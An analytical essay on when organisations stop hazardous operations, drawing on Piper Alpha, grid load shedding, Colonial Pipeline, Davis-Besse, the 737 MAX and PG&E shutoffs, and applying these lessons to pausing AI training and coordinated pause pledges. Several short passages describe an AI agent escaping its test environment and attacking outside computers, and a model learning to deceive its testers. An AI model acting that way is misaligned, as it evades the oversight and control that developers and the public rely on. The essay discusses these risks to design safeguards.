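At Piper Alpha, the people with the power to stop the flow of oil worked on other platforms. A leak caused an explosion on Piper, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, at about 10 pm on 6 July 1988, and the disaster killed 167 people. Pipelines linked Piper to Claymore, also run by Occidental, and to Tartan, which belonged to Texaco. After the explosion, Claymore and Tartan kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system, and that oil could feed the fire through damaged pipes on Piper.

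The gas pipelines then failed in turn, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal of the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The line to Tartan burst at about 10.20 pm and initially released about 3 tonnes of gas a second. A line carrying gas from the Frigg field burst at about 10.50 pm, in an explosion that killed two of a rescue boat's crew and six men they had just pulled from the sea. The line to Claymore burst at about 11.20 pm.

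According to BTW Media, the managers of the platforms connected to Piper controlled production and shutdown on their own installations, which Piper's manager could not directly control. On that account, the managers of the connected platforms already had the power to stop. In the version most people repeat, however, Claymore's manager went on pumping because he had no permission from shore to stop, and the companies wanted to avoid a restart that would take days.

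Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had the impression that the senior staff on both platforms had not been prepared for this type of emergency. Their lack of preparation explains the delay better than a lack of formal authority does. A manager who has never rehearsed a fire on another platform will probably call his superiors first and lose minutes trying to reach them.

The restart cost may have made the managers more inclined to check before stopping production, just as it makes mine owners slow to close a mine. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because the managers may also have expected Piper's crew to put the fire out. Ownership does not explain the delay, because Occidental and Texaco both kept pumping. Occidental would have been protecting its own platform and crew by stopping Claymore, while Texaco would have been giving up production mainly to help another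 company.

Stopping would also have prevented only part of the harm. The gas pipelines held large quantities of pressurised gas, and closing a valve at the far end would not have emptied them. Halting oil production earlier could have weakened the fire and perhaps given the men on Piper more time before the pipes failed. BTW Media concludes that connected platforms needed explicit, rehearsed rules for a major accident on a neighbouring platform. With such rules, managers would not have had to decide during the fire whether to stop production.

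### Cutting off Cleveland

Electricity grid operators have an emergency stop called load shedding. When lines are overloaded, they cut power to some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. On 14 August 2003, operators in Ohio did not shed load, and a local problem became a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, three high-voltage lines serving the Cleveland area failed in succession. The local utility, FirstEnergy, did not notice at first because its alarm software had stopped working. By about 3.46 pm, staff there and at neighbouring utilities had begun to understand the danger. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the only way to avert the blackout by then might have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around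 Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried to do this, and a fourth line failed 20 minutes later. The failures then spread across the region within minutes.

The blackout interrupted about 61,800 megawatts of demand, about 41 times the cut that might have prevented it. Estimates of its cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion. By the cost-loss rule, the cut would have been worthwhile even if a wider blackout had seemed fairly unlikely. But the operators had 20 minutes to reach that conclusion, and they had only just learned that their screens were wrong.

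Shedding load is also hard to defend afterwards, because the customers who lose power know who cut them off, while the people protected by the cut never learn that they were in danger. The Task Force therefore recommended shielding operators from liability and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

Officials did less than this recommendation called for. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on Implementation of Recommendations* recorded in 2006 that some American state regulators had said informally that operators were already adequately protected. The federal energy regulator offered to consider liability limits case by case, as companies proposed them. Canadian authorities thought their existing laws were enough.

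The Task Force then concluded that no further action was needed, though it called retaliation a powerful disincentive and asked for constant vigilance against it. That conclusion offers little reassurance to an operator about to black out a city, because a state regulator's informal view would not bind a court and a limit negotiated by one company would not cover others.

Mandatory reliability standards that came into force in the United States in 2007 required grid operators to shed load (cut power to some customers) rather than risk failures that would spread across the grid. They also required companies to give control-room staff the authority to act. A company that breaks such a standard can be fined, so an operator who hesitates now risks a fine for the employer as well as a wider grid failure. An operator who sheds load can answer complaints by explaining that the standards required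 it.

Despite the duty, the Federal Power Act still gave grid owners and operators no liability protection in emergencies, according to a presidential advisory council report described by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018). The council suggested that Congress extend such protection.

Operators have nevertheless shed load on a much larger scale since then. During the freeze of February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered cuts of up to about 20,000 megawatts, and it later said that the grid had been less than five minutes from a total collapse. Customers sued, and in 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that the operator had sovereign immunity, which protects governments from lawsuits. The operator had not known in 2021 that it would win, but a clear duty and an obvious emergency were apparently enough for it to act.

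### An hour at Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries more than 100 million gallons of fuel a day from Texas towards New York, nearly half of what the East Coast uses. Just before 5 am on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer from criminals who had locked the company's files. The employee told the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told Congress that staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5.55 am and had confirmed by 6.10 am that all 5,500 miles were shut.

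The supervisor could act without persuading colleagues or waiting for the chief executive. His order protected the computers that run the pipeline, in case the attackers reached them from the office network. Blount later said that he stood by his employees' decision "to do what they were trained to do", according to KVIA's *Colonial Pipeline CEO grilled on Capitol Hill after crippling ransomware attack*. He said this a month after the event, but other employees will remember his support the next time they find something alarming.

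Blount also told a House committee that if there was "even a one percent chance" that a criminal had reached the operating system, "then you shut that pipeline down" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). By the cost-loss rule, a 1 per cent threshold for stopping is right if losing control of the pipeline would cost 100 times as much as closing it. Blount was defending a decision that others had already made, so the figure is better read as the company's attitude than as a calculation made at 5 am.

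Much of the harm from the shutdown fell on the public. The pipeline was shut for six days, during which it would normally have carried about 600 million gallons. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), senators recalled that drivers bought fuel in a panic, prices rose and many petrol stations ran dry. Colonial lost revenue but did not have to compensate drivers who couldn't get to work. A company in that position can set a lower threshold for stopping than society might choose, although Colonial would not have borne all the damage from a hijacked pipeline either.

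Colonial found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. The stop may have been unnecessary, or it may have kept them out. CNN reported at the time that the company was worried it would be unable to bill its customers. That could help explain why the pipeline stayed shut for six days, but it is a less likely reason for the original order, which a supervisor gave within an hour of reading a ransom note.

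Colonial stopped the pipeline quickly but was slow to restart it. Many of the employees who knew how to run the system by hand were retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. The company ran some segments manually, but executives thought it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart with the computers. Blount himself decided to pay the ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. The federal pipeline regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1 million, in part because Colonial had planned poorly for a manual restart.

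The Ford and Colonial cases suggest that the disruption a stop causes does not by itself determine whether people use it. At Ford's Dearborn plant, workers hardly ever pulled the stop cord, even though a pull cost the company almost nothing. The cord was new, and the workers had long-standing reasons to distrust the people who would respond to it. At Colonial, a supervisor ordered a stop in about the time it takes to hold a meeting, even though it disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. The supervisor had a clear role and had been trained in what to do.

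### What carries over to AI developers

An engineer at an AI company who wants to halt a training run has one advantage over the workers at Richmond. Training software regularly saves copies of the model, so a brief halt loses only the time it lasts and the work since the last copy. The company could use Toyota's design almost unchanged. Any engineer could raise an alert that summons a senior colleague, and the run would stop at the next saved copy unless the two resolved the problem first.

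OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts already works this way. Such a delay is safe only if the system can't do serious harm before it ends. A badly fitted door does no further damage while the car rolls on to the fixed position, but an AI agent that has found a way out of its test environment can do a great deal in half an hour. A developer might therefore allow half an hour for a model that is failing to learn and none for one that is contacting outside computers.

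Stopping criteria written in advance should also transfer well to AI testing. OpenAI's tests continued after two warnings before the July attack, much as Chevron's leaking unit kept running in 2010. A written list of events that end a test would spare staff an argument with the colleagues running it. The list will be less complete than a refinery's, because engineers have studied leaking pipes for a century and misbehaving agents for only a few years, so staff would still need the right to stop a test for unforeseen reasons.

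Hugging Face also faced a problem much like the one at Piper Alpha. It could block the agents at its own end but couldn't control the computers at OpenAI that were running them. Companies whose systems connect could agree beforehand on whom to call and what each will shut down at the other's request, and then practise the procedure. Such an agreement would cover individual incidents and wouldn't limit anyone's output, so it should raise fewer antitrust problems than a joint pause.

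In some ways, AI staff have less reason to stop work than industrial workers do. The firefighters at Richmond were standing next to the pipe, and even the risk to their own lives did not make them stop the job. A researcher who lets a doubtful training run continue is usually in no physical danger, and the people who might suffer are strangers. The signs of trouble are also harder to see than the white vapour at Richmond. Showing that a model has learned to deceive its testers may take days of analysis, and until then the researcher has only a suspicion to justify risking a deadline.

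The largest difference between these cases and AI development is how much a stop helps competitors. A minute's halt at Toyota doesn't help Ford. While Colonial was shut, nobody could build another pipeline to take its customers. If Chevron had closed its crude unit for a few weeks, other refineries would have sold more fuel, but Chevron could have won the business back by reopening. If a frontier AI developer stops for several months, a rival may have released something better by the time it resumes.

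That difference hardly affects brief, local stops. If an engineer halts one run for an afternoon, the company loses some computing time and no rival would notice. Developers therefore have little competitive reason to withhold this authority from their staff, and a good reason to thank people who use it mistakenly. If the investigation then finds a fault that will take three months to repair, the decision passes to the company's leaders, who will be thinking about their rivals, as the supervisor at Colonial never had to.

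## How do regulators and utilities act when a shutdown is costly, or cheap?

By 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The plant was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the NRC had found control-room staff asleep in 1987. In November 2001 the NRC's staff drafted an order to shut down a second plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio. The owner objected to the cost, and the NRC accepted a later shutdown date. Other authorities and companies have halted operations much more readily, sometimes because somebody else was paying.

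### Seven more weeks at Davis-Besse

A steel vessel holds a reactor's fuel and the hot, pressurised water that cools it. At Davis-Besse, 69 tubes called nozzles passed through the vessel's lid. Early in 2001, engineers at another plant found cracks running around some of the nozzles there. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. If the backup systems then failed, the fuel would probably melt.

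In August the NRC asked the owners of the 12 reactors most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The inspections required a shutdown. By November, ten of the reactors had passed inspection or had a shutdown planned before the deadline, and the NRC gave an eleventh 19 extra days. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

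The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reconstructed the negotiations in a report that Arora (2013) reprints in *Davis-Besse*. FirstEnergy told the regulator that an extra shutdown so soon before refuelling would be expensive and might leave northwestern Ohio short of electricity in winter. Inspection equipment was scarce, and new fuel would not arrive before mid-February. Power companies had once passed most such costs on to their customers, but since deregulation shareholders had paid more of them.

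The NRC's staff were unconvinced at first. In their memorandum with the draft order, they warned that without inspections nobody could assure "adequate protection of the public health and safety". On 27 November a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president that the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. The same afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and take several other precautions.

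The next day, an associate director asked a dozen or so colleagues to choose between the offer and the order. Three chose the order. The associate director then asked whether they expected a nozzle to fail before 16 February. Everybody thought that unlikely, and the NRC never issued the order. But the second question left out how bad a failure would be. Under the cost-loss rule, an unlikely accident can still justify a stop if the damage would be severe enough, so the three could have been right to vote for a shutdown even though they also thought a failure unlikely.

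After the plant shut down, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the leaking cooling water had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, still kept the water in, and it had begun to bulge.

### What part the owner's costs played

The Inspector General concluded that a desire to spare FirstEnergy money had driven the delay "in large part". The NRC also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The official who made the final decision told investigators that he could consider an owner's "business case" as long as safety came first.

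In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected four of the five findings as "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had accepted the delay only after agreeing that it was safe, and that the cracks had turned out to be within the range they predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion. He conceded only that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions.

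Meserve was right that hindsight makes the staff look worse, but they had called continued operation unacceptable less than two weeks before they allowed it, and little had changed in between except FirstEnergy's offer of precautions. One NRC official later described the precautions to GAO as "window dressing". The staff had valued one of them, an operator whose only job would be to start the emergency cooling, but FirstEnergy had never meant to free anyone from other duties. GAO looked for records showing whether money had driven the decision and found none. The NRC had kept no notes of the decisive meeting and took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasoning.

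GAO described the demand for proof as a Catch-22, because the NRC could prove there was a leak only by closing the plant and looking. The commissioners' assistants also wanted to know why the reactor would be more dangerous on 5 January than on 31 December. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the end-of-year deadline for convenience. The same objection applies to almost any deadline, so a regulator that has to answer it can postpone a stop indefinitely.

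The dispute over the size of the risk had a similar flaw. The NRC put the chance that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC's figure for the extra seven weeks was about 1 in 200,000. GAO objected that the annual rate was more than five times the level at which the NRC normally refused a change to a plant's licence, and that the seven-week figure was ten times a guideline for temporary changes. NRC (2004) replied that only the seven-week figure mattered, because nobody had proposed running for another year, and that this figure was acceptable. A shorter delay does carry less risk, but seven such delays add up to almost a year, and each would have passed the same test.

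If the NRC was right to put the risk at 1 in 200,000, FirstEnergy had a strong case for waiting. In 2006 the company agreed to a $28 million settlement, including more than $23 million in fines. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspections. If waiting was worth $23 million, a risk that small would justify a shutdown only if the accident would cost more than $4.6 trillion. The owner's costs would therefore have outweighed the danger even if the staff had given them no special weight.

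The estimate was wrong because it ignored corrosion. The NRC had not calculated its margin of error, which GAO's consultants thought would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. Much of the evidence had also come from FirstEnergy, which admitted in the 2006 settlement that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running. An owner that loses money by stopping has a reason to understate the danger, so a high shutdown cost can distort the probability estimate that a regulator weighs against that cost.

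The NRC pointed out that a shutdown in December would have revealed the same corrosion, so the delay prolonged the danger by seven weeks. It probably added little damage, because the acid had been corroding the lid for years. Repairs and replacement power during the two-year closure cost $600 million, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*, and the company might have avoided much of that by cleaning and inspecting the lid properly in the 1990s.

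GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to close a plant. The NRC refused because it thought its rules already covered the vast majority of cases and its senior managers could decide the rest. Those managers had decided the Davis-Besse case using guidance meant for licence changes, which listed five safety principles but did not explain what to do if a plant failed some of them. The staff had judged that Davis-Besse did not clearly meet four of the five.

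### How the 737 MAX groundings spread

Only the NRC could order Davis-Besse to close. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia, dozens of authorities could each ground the aircraft in their own territory.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | China, then Indonesia | Grounded their own airlines' aircraft |
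| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain and others, then the EU's aviation agency | Stopped flights by foreign airlines too |
| 13th | Canada, then the United States a few hours later | Grounded the aircraft |

China took the largest risk in grounding the MAX. Aviation authorities usually follow the regulator that first certified an aircraft. For the MAX, that was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which assured them on 11 March that the aircraft was airworthy. If the two crashes had turned out to be unrelated, China would have idled 96 new aircraft and embarrassed its regulator for nothing. It was also in a trade war with the United States, so a mistake would have looked political. But the grounded aircraft were less than 3 per cent of the country's airliners, and the state owned the largest airlines that flew them.

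Each grounding made the next one easier. Indonesia could point to China's decision. Once Singapore and Britain had closed their airspace to the MAX, an airline elsewhere could no longer fly it to either country, so it had less to lose if its own government grounded the aircraft. Two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back. Passengers were also asking airlines which aircraft they would be on. If a third crash had happened, a regulator that had let the MAX keep flying would have had to explain it alone.

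This effect was weak in the United States. American airlines flew their 74 MAX aircraft mostly on domestic routes, which no foreign regulator could close. Boeing was also one of the country's largest exporters, and its chief executive called President Trump on 12 March to defend the aircraft. Grounding the MAX would also have meant that the FAA was admitting a mistake. The agency had certified the aircraft and let it keep flying after the first crash, even though its own analysis in December 2018 had predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault.

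The FAA explained the delay differently. It wanted data linking the two crashes, and it acted when refined satellite tracks showed that both aircraft had climbed and dived in a similar way. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the MAX sooner. One engineer had made a rough estimate of the risk, which an official described as a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. Senior officials preferred to wait for better data. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator wanted firmer evidence to stop than to continue.

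The other regulators had no better evidence than the FAA, but they required less before acting. They probably expected the grounding to last weeks, but the MAX did not carry American passengers again until December 2020. By then, Boeing had put the cost at more than $18 billion, so the regulators that acted first had greatly underestimated how long and costly the grounding would be.

A country that grounds an aircraft protects its own passengers immediately, even if no other country does the same. The cascade of groundings in March 2019 is therefore an optimistic comparison for AI. A developer that pauses alone does not protect its own customers or country from a rival's model, so it depends much more on others pausing too.

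### When customers pay for the shutoff

California's electric companies can prevent fires by cutting off power before a windstorm, so that a broken line cannot start one. The company makes the decision, and its customers go without power. Grid operators shed load to keep the rest of the grid running, but in these shutoffs the power line itself is the danger.

In California, a utility whose power line starts a fire may have to pay for the damage even if it was not careless. The state's constitution requires compensation when the government takes or damages private property for public use, and courts apply the same principle, called inverse condemnation, to private utilities. In November 2018 a worn hook on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) line failed and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, expecting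 fire claims of up to $30 billion, and later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

PG&E had warned customers in the area that it might cut their power that week, but called off the shutoff. Its plan did not cover the high-voltage line that started the fire, so the shutoff would not have prevented the fire. Still, PG&E had strong reason to cut power more readily the next autumn, and its customers had little chance of making it pay for their losses from a shutoff.

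Anthony Gantner, a PG&E customer, sued the company for $2.5 billion on behalf of everyone who lost power in its autumn 2019 shutoffs. He argued that PG&E had made the shutoffs necessary by neglecting its lines for years, and did not dispute that they were necessary on the day. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), California's supreme court held that the lawsuit could not proceed because it would interfere with the state utilities commission's supervision of shutoffs. A company that has neglected its lines can therefore be sued by fire victims if it leaves the power on and causes a fire, but if it shuts the power off, its customers have to rely on the commission.

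On 9 October 2019 PG&E began cutting power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, affecting about two million people. Its website crashed, and thousands of customers received no warning, including hundreds who had registered a medical need for electricity. Michael Wara, an energy specialist at Stanford, estimated that the shutoff could cost California's economy as much as $2.5 billion. He made the estimate while the shutoff was still under way, and most of the total came from assumed losses to businesses, so the true figure could be far lower. On 26 October PG&E cut power again, this time to more than 900,000 accounts.

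Some of the benefit was visible afterwards, which is rare for a preventive stop. Inspectors found more than 100 places where the October wind had damaged PG&E's equipment or blown branches onto its lines. Not all of these would have started a fire, but the danger was real. A shutoff could also miss a dangerous line. The Kincade Fire began on 23 October near a high-voltage PG&E line that was still live, although the company had cut power to the local lines around it.

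California's regulators had anticipated the conflict of interest. When San Diego's electric company asked in 2008 for permission to make such shutoffs, the commission refused because the company had not shown that the benefits would outweigh the harm to customers. It allowed them in 2012, with a review after each one, and later required companies to treat them as a last resort. After October 2019, it added rules on warnings and on restoring power quickly.

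The commission also made shutoffs more expensive for the companies. In 2021 it penalized PG&E $106 million for its conduct in 2019, though $86 million of that was credit the company had already given customers. It also stopped the companies from using later bills to recover revenue from sales lost during a shutoff, as they otherwise could. Both measures gave PG&E a reason to cut off fewer people for less time, though neither came close to making it pay for the whole harm.

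Hawaii's main electric company, Hawaiian Electric, had no programme for shutting off power pre-emptively. On 8 August 2023, high winds brought down its lines above Lahaina, on the island of Maui. Investigators concluded that the fire that killed 102 people there started that morning, when power returned to a broken line, and flared up again in the afternoon, after firefighters had left.

Hawaiian Electric gave a serious reason for not having a shutoff programme. Lahaina's water pumps needed electricity, so a shutoff could have left firefighters without water, and some residents depended on medical equipment. Liability for fires was also less certain in Hawaii, where the courts had not established California's strict rule for electric companies. The company later agreed to pay about $2 billion towards a settlement and began a shutoff programme in July 2024. California had used shutoffs too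 widely and clumsily, but it was worse to have no shutoff programme at all.

### Circuit breakers in China and the United States

A stock-market circuit breaker halts trading automatically when an index falls by a set amount, so nobody has to decide in the moment whether to use it. The halt gives traders time to think and to find buyers. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, and China's began operating on 4 January 2016.

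The Chinese rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 per cent. The index fell 5 per cent on the first afternoon. When trading resumed, it fell to the second limit in about seven minutes. On 7 January it reached the first limit 12 minutes after the market opened and the second almost as soon as trading resumed, so trading was over before ten o'clock. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

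The likely cause is what economists call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, showed in a 1994 model how a price limit can draw the price towards the limit. Traders who fear a halt sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares. Their selling lowers the price, which brings the halt closer and gives other traders a reason to sell sooner.

Suppose the index is down 6 per cent and a trader expects to gain 1 per cent by waiting until the end of the day. If the market closes before then, she will lose 5 per cent because she can't sell overnight. She should sell now if she thinks the chance of a closure is above one in six. Each sale raises that chance for everyone else, so a small group of nervous traders can lead calmer ones to sell too, even without bad news.

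China's limits were only two percentage points apart, which left almost no room for prices to settle after the first halt. The American limits are 7, 13 and 20 per cent. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 index fell by 7 per cent on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The fall never reached 13 per cent. A group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rule. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so researchers have little opportunity to see traders hurrying to trade before a halt.

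Studies of other markets differ on how strong the magnet effect is. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found signs of it in New York in October 1997, when traders hurried to trade before a halt. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of the effect near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a five-minute auction. Sellers probably lose too little from a five-minute halt to rush to trade before it.

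The breaker did not cause all of China's losses that week. Investors were already worried about the economy and the falling currency, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The main index fell another 5 per cent on 11 January, when no breaker was in force. The breaker may have hastened the falls of 4 and 7 January without being the reason people wanted to sell.

An announced threshold for halting AI development could have a magnet effect too. If developers expected a government to freeze all training runs above a certain size next month, they would have a reason to start their largest runs this month, with less preparation. Similarly, Lueck and Michael (2003) found that North Carolina landowners with rare woodpeckers nesting nearby were more likely to cut down their trees, and to cut them young, before the birds could move in and bring restrictions under the Endangered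 Species Act. A government could reduce this incentive by applying a halt to runs already under way, or by making the first halt short.

### When one party can stop everyone

In the old Polish parliament, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Between 1573 and 1763, about a third of the sessions produced no laws. Foreign powers learned to bribe a single deputy when they wanted Poland to do nothing.

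Bribery makes this kind of power worse, but honest people would overuse it too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several well-meaning parties each estimate an action's net benefit, with some error. If any of them can act alone, the action happens whenever the highest estimate is positive. That estimate is probably too high, and adding more parties makes a large error more likely.

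Suppose a stop affects five parties, and each independently misjudges one situation in ten. The table compares rules for how many of the five must agree before everything stops.

| Who can stop everything | Chance of a needless stop when there is no danger | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen party | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any two of the five | 8% | 0.05% |
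| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

If real and false dangers are equally common, letting any one of the five parties stop everything is better than requiring three of them only if missing a danger does more than about 47 times as much harm as a needless stop. If only one situation in 100 is dangerous, it has to do more than 4,600 times as much harm. Requiring two of the five is a good compromise, because it causes slightly fewer needless stops than leaving the decision to one chosen party and still misses almost nothing. In practice, the five would read the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so a majority would be less reliable than the table suggests.

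Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that the parties share their evidence, let a majority decide, or become more reluctant to act alone. Someone about to do what nobody else has done should ask why the others held back. This is good advice if the others considered acting and decided against it, but it is dangerous in a volunteer's dilemma, where they may all be waiting for somebody else. A rider on the escalator at Davis station who took the crowd's inaction as evidence against acting would also have walked past.

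In AI development as a whole, the unilateralist's curse mostly leads to too much building rather than too much pausing. If five developers can each build a dangerous system and four decide not to, the most optimistic one still builds it. A developer that pauses alone is not an example of the curse, because the others can carry on.

Overuse would become a risk if one party's alarm could halt the others. In Alaga and Schuett's proposed coordinated pausing scheme, one developer's failed test would lead its rivals to pause similar models. A developer that had fallen behind might then welcome a failed test, or run tests until it got one. Requiring a second laboratory to reproduce the result would discourage this and catch honest mistakes, but would add a short delay. The delay matters less for a training run than for an agent already attacking other computers.

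### When a stop is too cheap

A stop is too cheap when the party that orders it pays for only a small part of the harm it causes. Munich Re, a reinsurer, put the damage from the Camp Fire at $16.5 billion. If a shutoff would prevent such a fire but cost the public $2.5 billion, cutting the power makes sense for society when the chance of the fire is above 15 per cent. A utility that would owe for all the fire damage, but lose only $86 million in credits to customers, would cut the power at anything above 0.5 per cent. If the chance was between 0.5 and 15 per cent, the utility would be protecting itself from liability at its customers' expense. The gap would be narrower if Wara's $2.5 billion estimate was too high, but the utility would have the same incentive.

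Charging the utility for the full harm from shutoffs would remove the gap, provided it also remained liable for all fire damage. If it could avoid paying for fires, it would leave the power on too long, as FirstEnergy kept its reactor running. The AI Kill Switch Act has a related weakness, because the government would not have to pay for the disruption its orders caused or for the damage from a dangerous model. Officials might therefore stop too much or too little, depending on which mistake they expected voters to blame them for.

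It is harmless for the party that stops to lose little by it, as long as everyone else loses little too. Toyota's workers pull the cord thousands of times a day, mostly over problems that turn out to be small, and hardly anyone loses by it. PG&E's October shutoffs also cost the company little, but a family that relied on an electric breathing machine had to find power for it elsewhere.

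## What would lower the cost of stopping?

PG&E left its customers to bear most of the cost of its shutoffs. But an AI developer can lower the cost of a stop for everyone, for example by saving its work before a halt or making sure that its rivals halt too. Some of these measures are already routine, while others are only proposals.

### Expense and restart

Developers already save checkpoints, the copies that let a training run continue after a halt, because chips fail. Meta reported in 2024 that pretraining of its Llama 3 model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, nearly nine times a day, yet the system spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Developers therefore have plenty of practice with brief halts and lose little training time to them.

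A developer that stops for safety reasons may have to go back further than the latest checkpoint. If a model has been learning to deceive its testers for three weeks, last night's checkpoint has the fault too. The developer needs a copy from before the deception began, and loses three weeks of training by going back to it. Storing old checkpoints costs little compared with training, but each one is another copy that a thief could steal.

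Checkpoints also don't shorten the tests and repairs a developer needs before it resumes, which were most of OpenAI's restart work in October. Before any stop, a developer could prepare those tests and decide which results would let it restart. In the earlier example of a firm waiting a week for a review, halving the $100 million restart cost would lower the threshold for stopping immediately from about 21 to 15 per cent.

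During a pause, a developer can use its chips to serve customers or do safety research, as Anthropic did in November. Suppose the hypothetical developer, which loses $50 million for each idle week, recovers $20 million of that by using its chips this way. Its eight-week stop would then cost $340 million instead of $500 million. If stopping would halve the expected loss, and the developer bears a tenth of that loss, its threshold for stopping would fall from 20 to about 14 per cent.

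But the more research continues during a pause, the less the pause slows AI down. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research goes on (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The small effect matters a great deal if the delay is meant to give safety research time to catch up, but hardly at all if it is meant to protect the model's weights before training starts.

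Drills reduce the cost of restarting by revealing what will break. Since 2006, Google has run disaster exercises in which staff deliberately disconnect systems to see which services fail. Colonial Pipeline would have benefited from such practice before it had to restart by hand. If a halt costs the hypothetical developer $50 million a week, a one-hour drill would cost about $300,000, plus the cost of anything that goes wrong.

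A developer can also save money for a pause. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. The policy did not specify an amount or create a separate fund. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic promised to write and practise procedures for pausing training, but left out the promise about finances. In February 2026, it also dropped the pledge to stop regardless of what its competitors did, which had been the main reason to save.

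A fund reserved for AI pauses could keep a start-up solvent while it stops, though it wouldn't make stopping any cheaper. American nuclear regulators make plant owners show that they will have enough money to dismantle their reactors, and many owners keep that money in a trust fund. Anthropic held $131 billion in June, enough to cover two to three years of payments under its cloud agreements at the average rate, even with no revenue, but its managers can spend that money on new chips instead. Small developers would have the most trouble filling a reserve fund, although they would need it most.

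### Promises that depend on other developers

A developer with enough money to stop could still fall behind its rivals. To protect its position, it could promise to stop only if a certain number of them also stop.

Suppose there are four developers. Each one that stops makes all four safer by 2 units and pays 1 unit in expenses. It also loses 2 units for every rival that carries on, and that rival gains those 2 units.

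| Developers that stop | Result for each that stops | Result for each that carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | – |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer gains 5 by carrying on, whatever the others do. Nobody stops, though each of the four would gain 7 if they all stopped.

Now suppose each of the four developers can make a binding promise to stop if the other three do. A developer that refuses can no longer get 12, because the others are then free to continue and everybody gets 0. It does better by joining and getting 7. Unlike in Granovetter's cascade, nobody has to go first, because a third party can collect the promises and announce when they all take effect.

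Any one developer can block a pause that rests on a conditional pledge. Tech Trenches criticized the pledge Anthropic gave in June for this weakness, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

If each developer promises to stop when two others do, three of them can stop even if the fourth doesn't, and get 3 each. The fourth then gets 12, so every developer would prefer to be the one that doesn't stop. Requiring two others is better when one developer has plainly refused, but if all four might agree, it is better to require three.

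A developer should not promise to stop if just one other does in this example, because each gets −1 if only two stop. A shorter pause might halve what each loses to a rival, and each would then get 1. Removing all their expenses instead would only let them break even. Here, protecting developers' competitive position does more to make a pause by only a few of them possible than saving them money.

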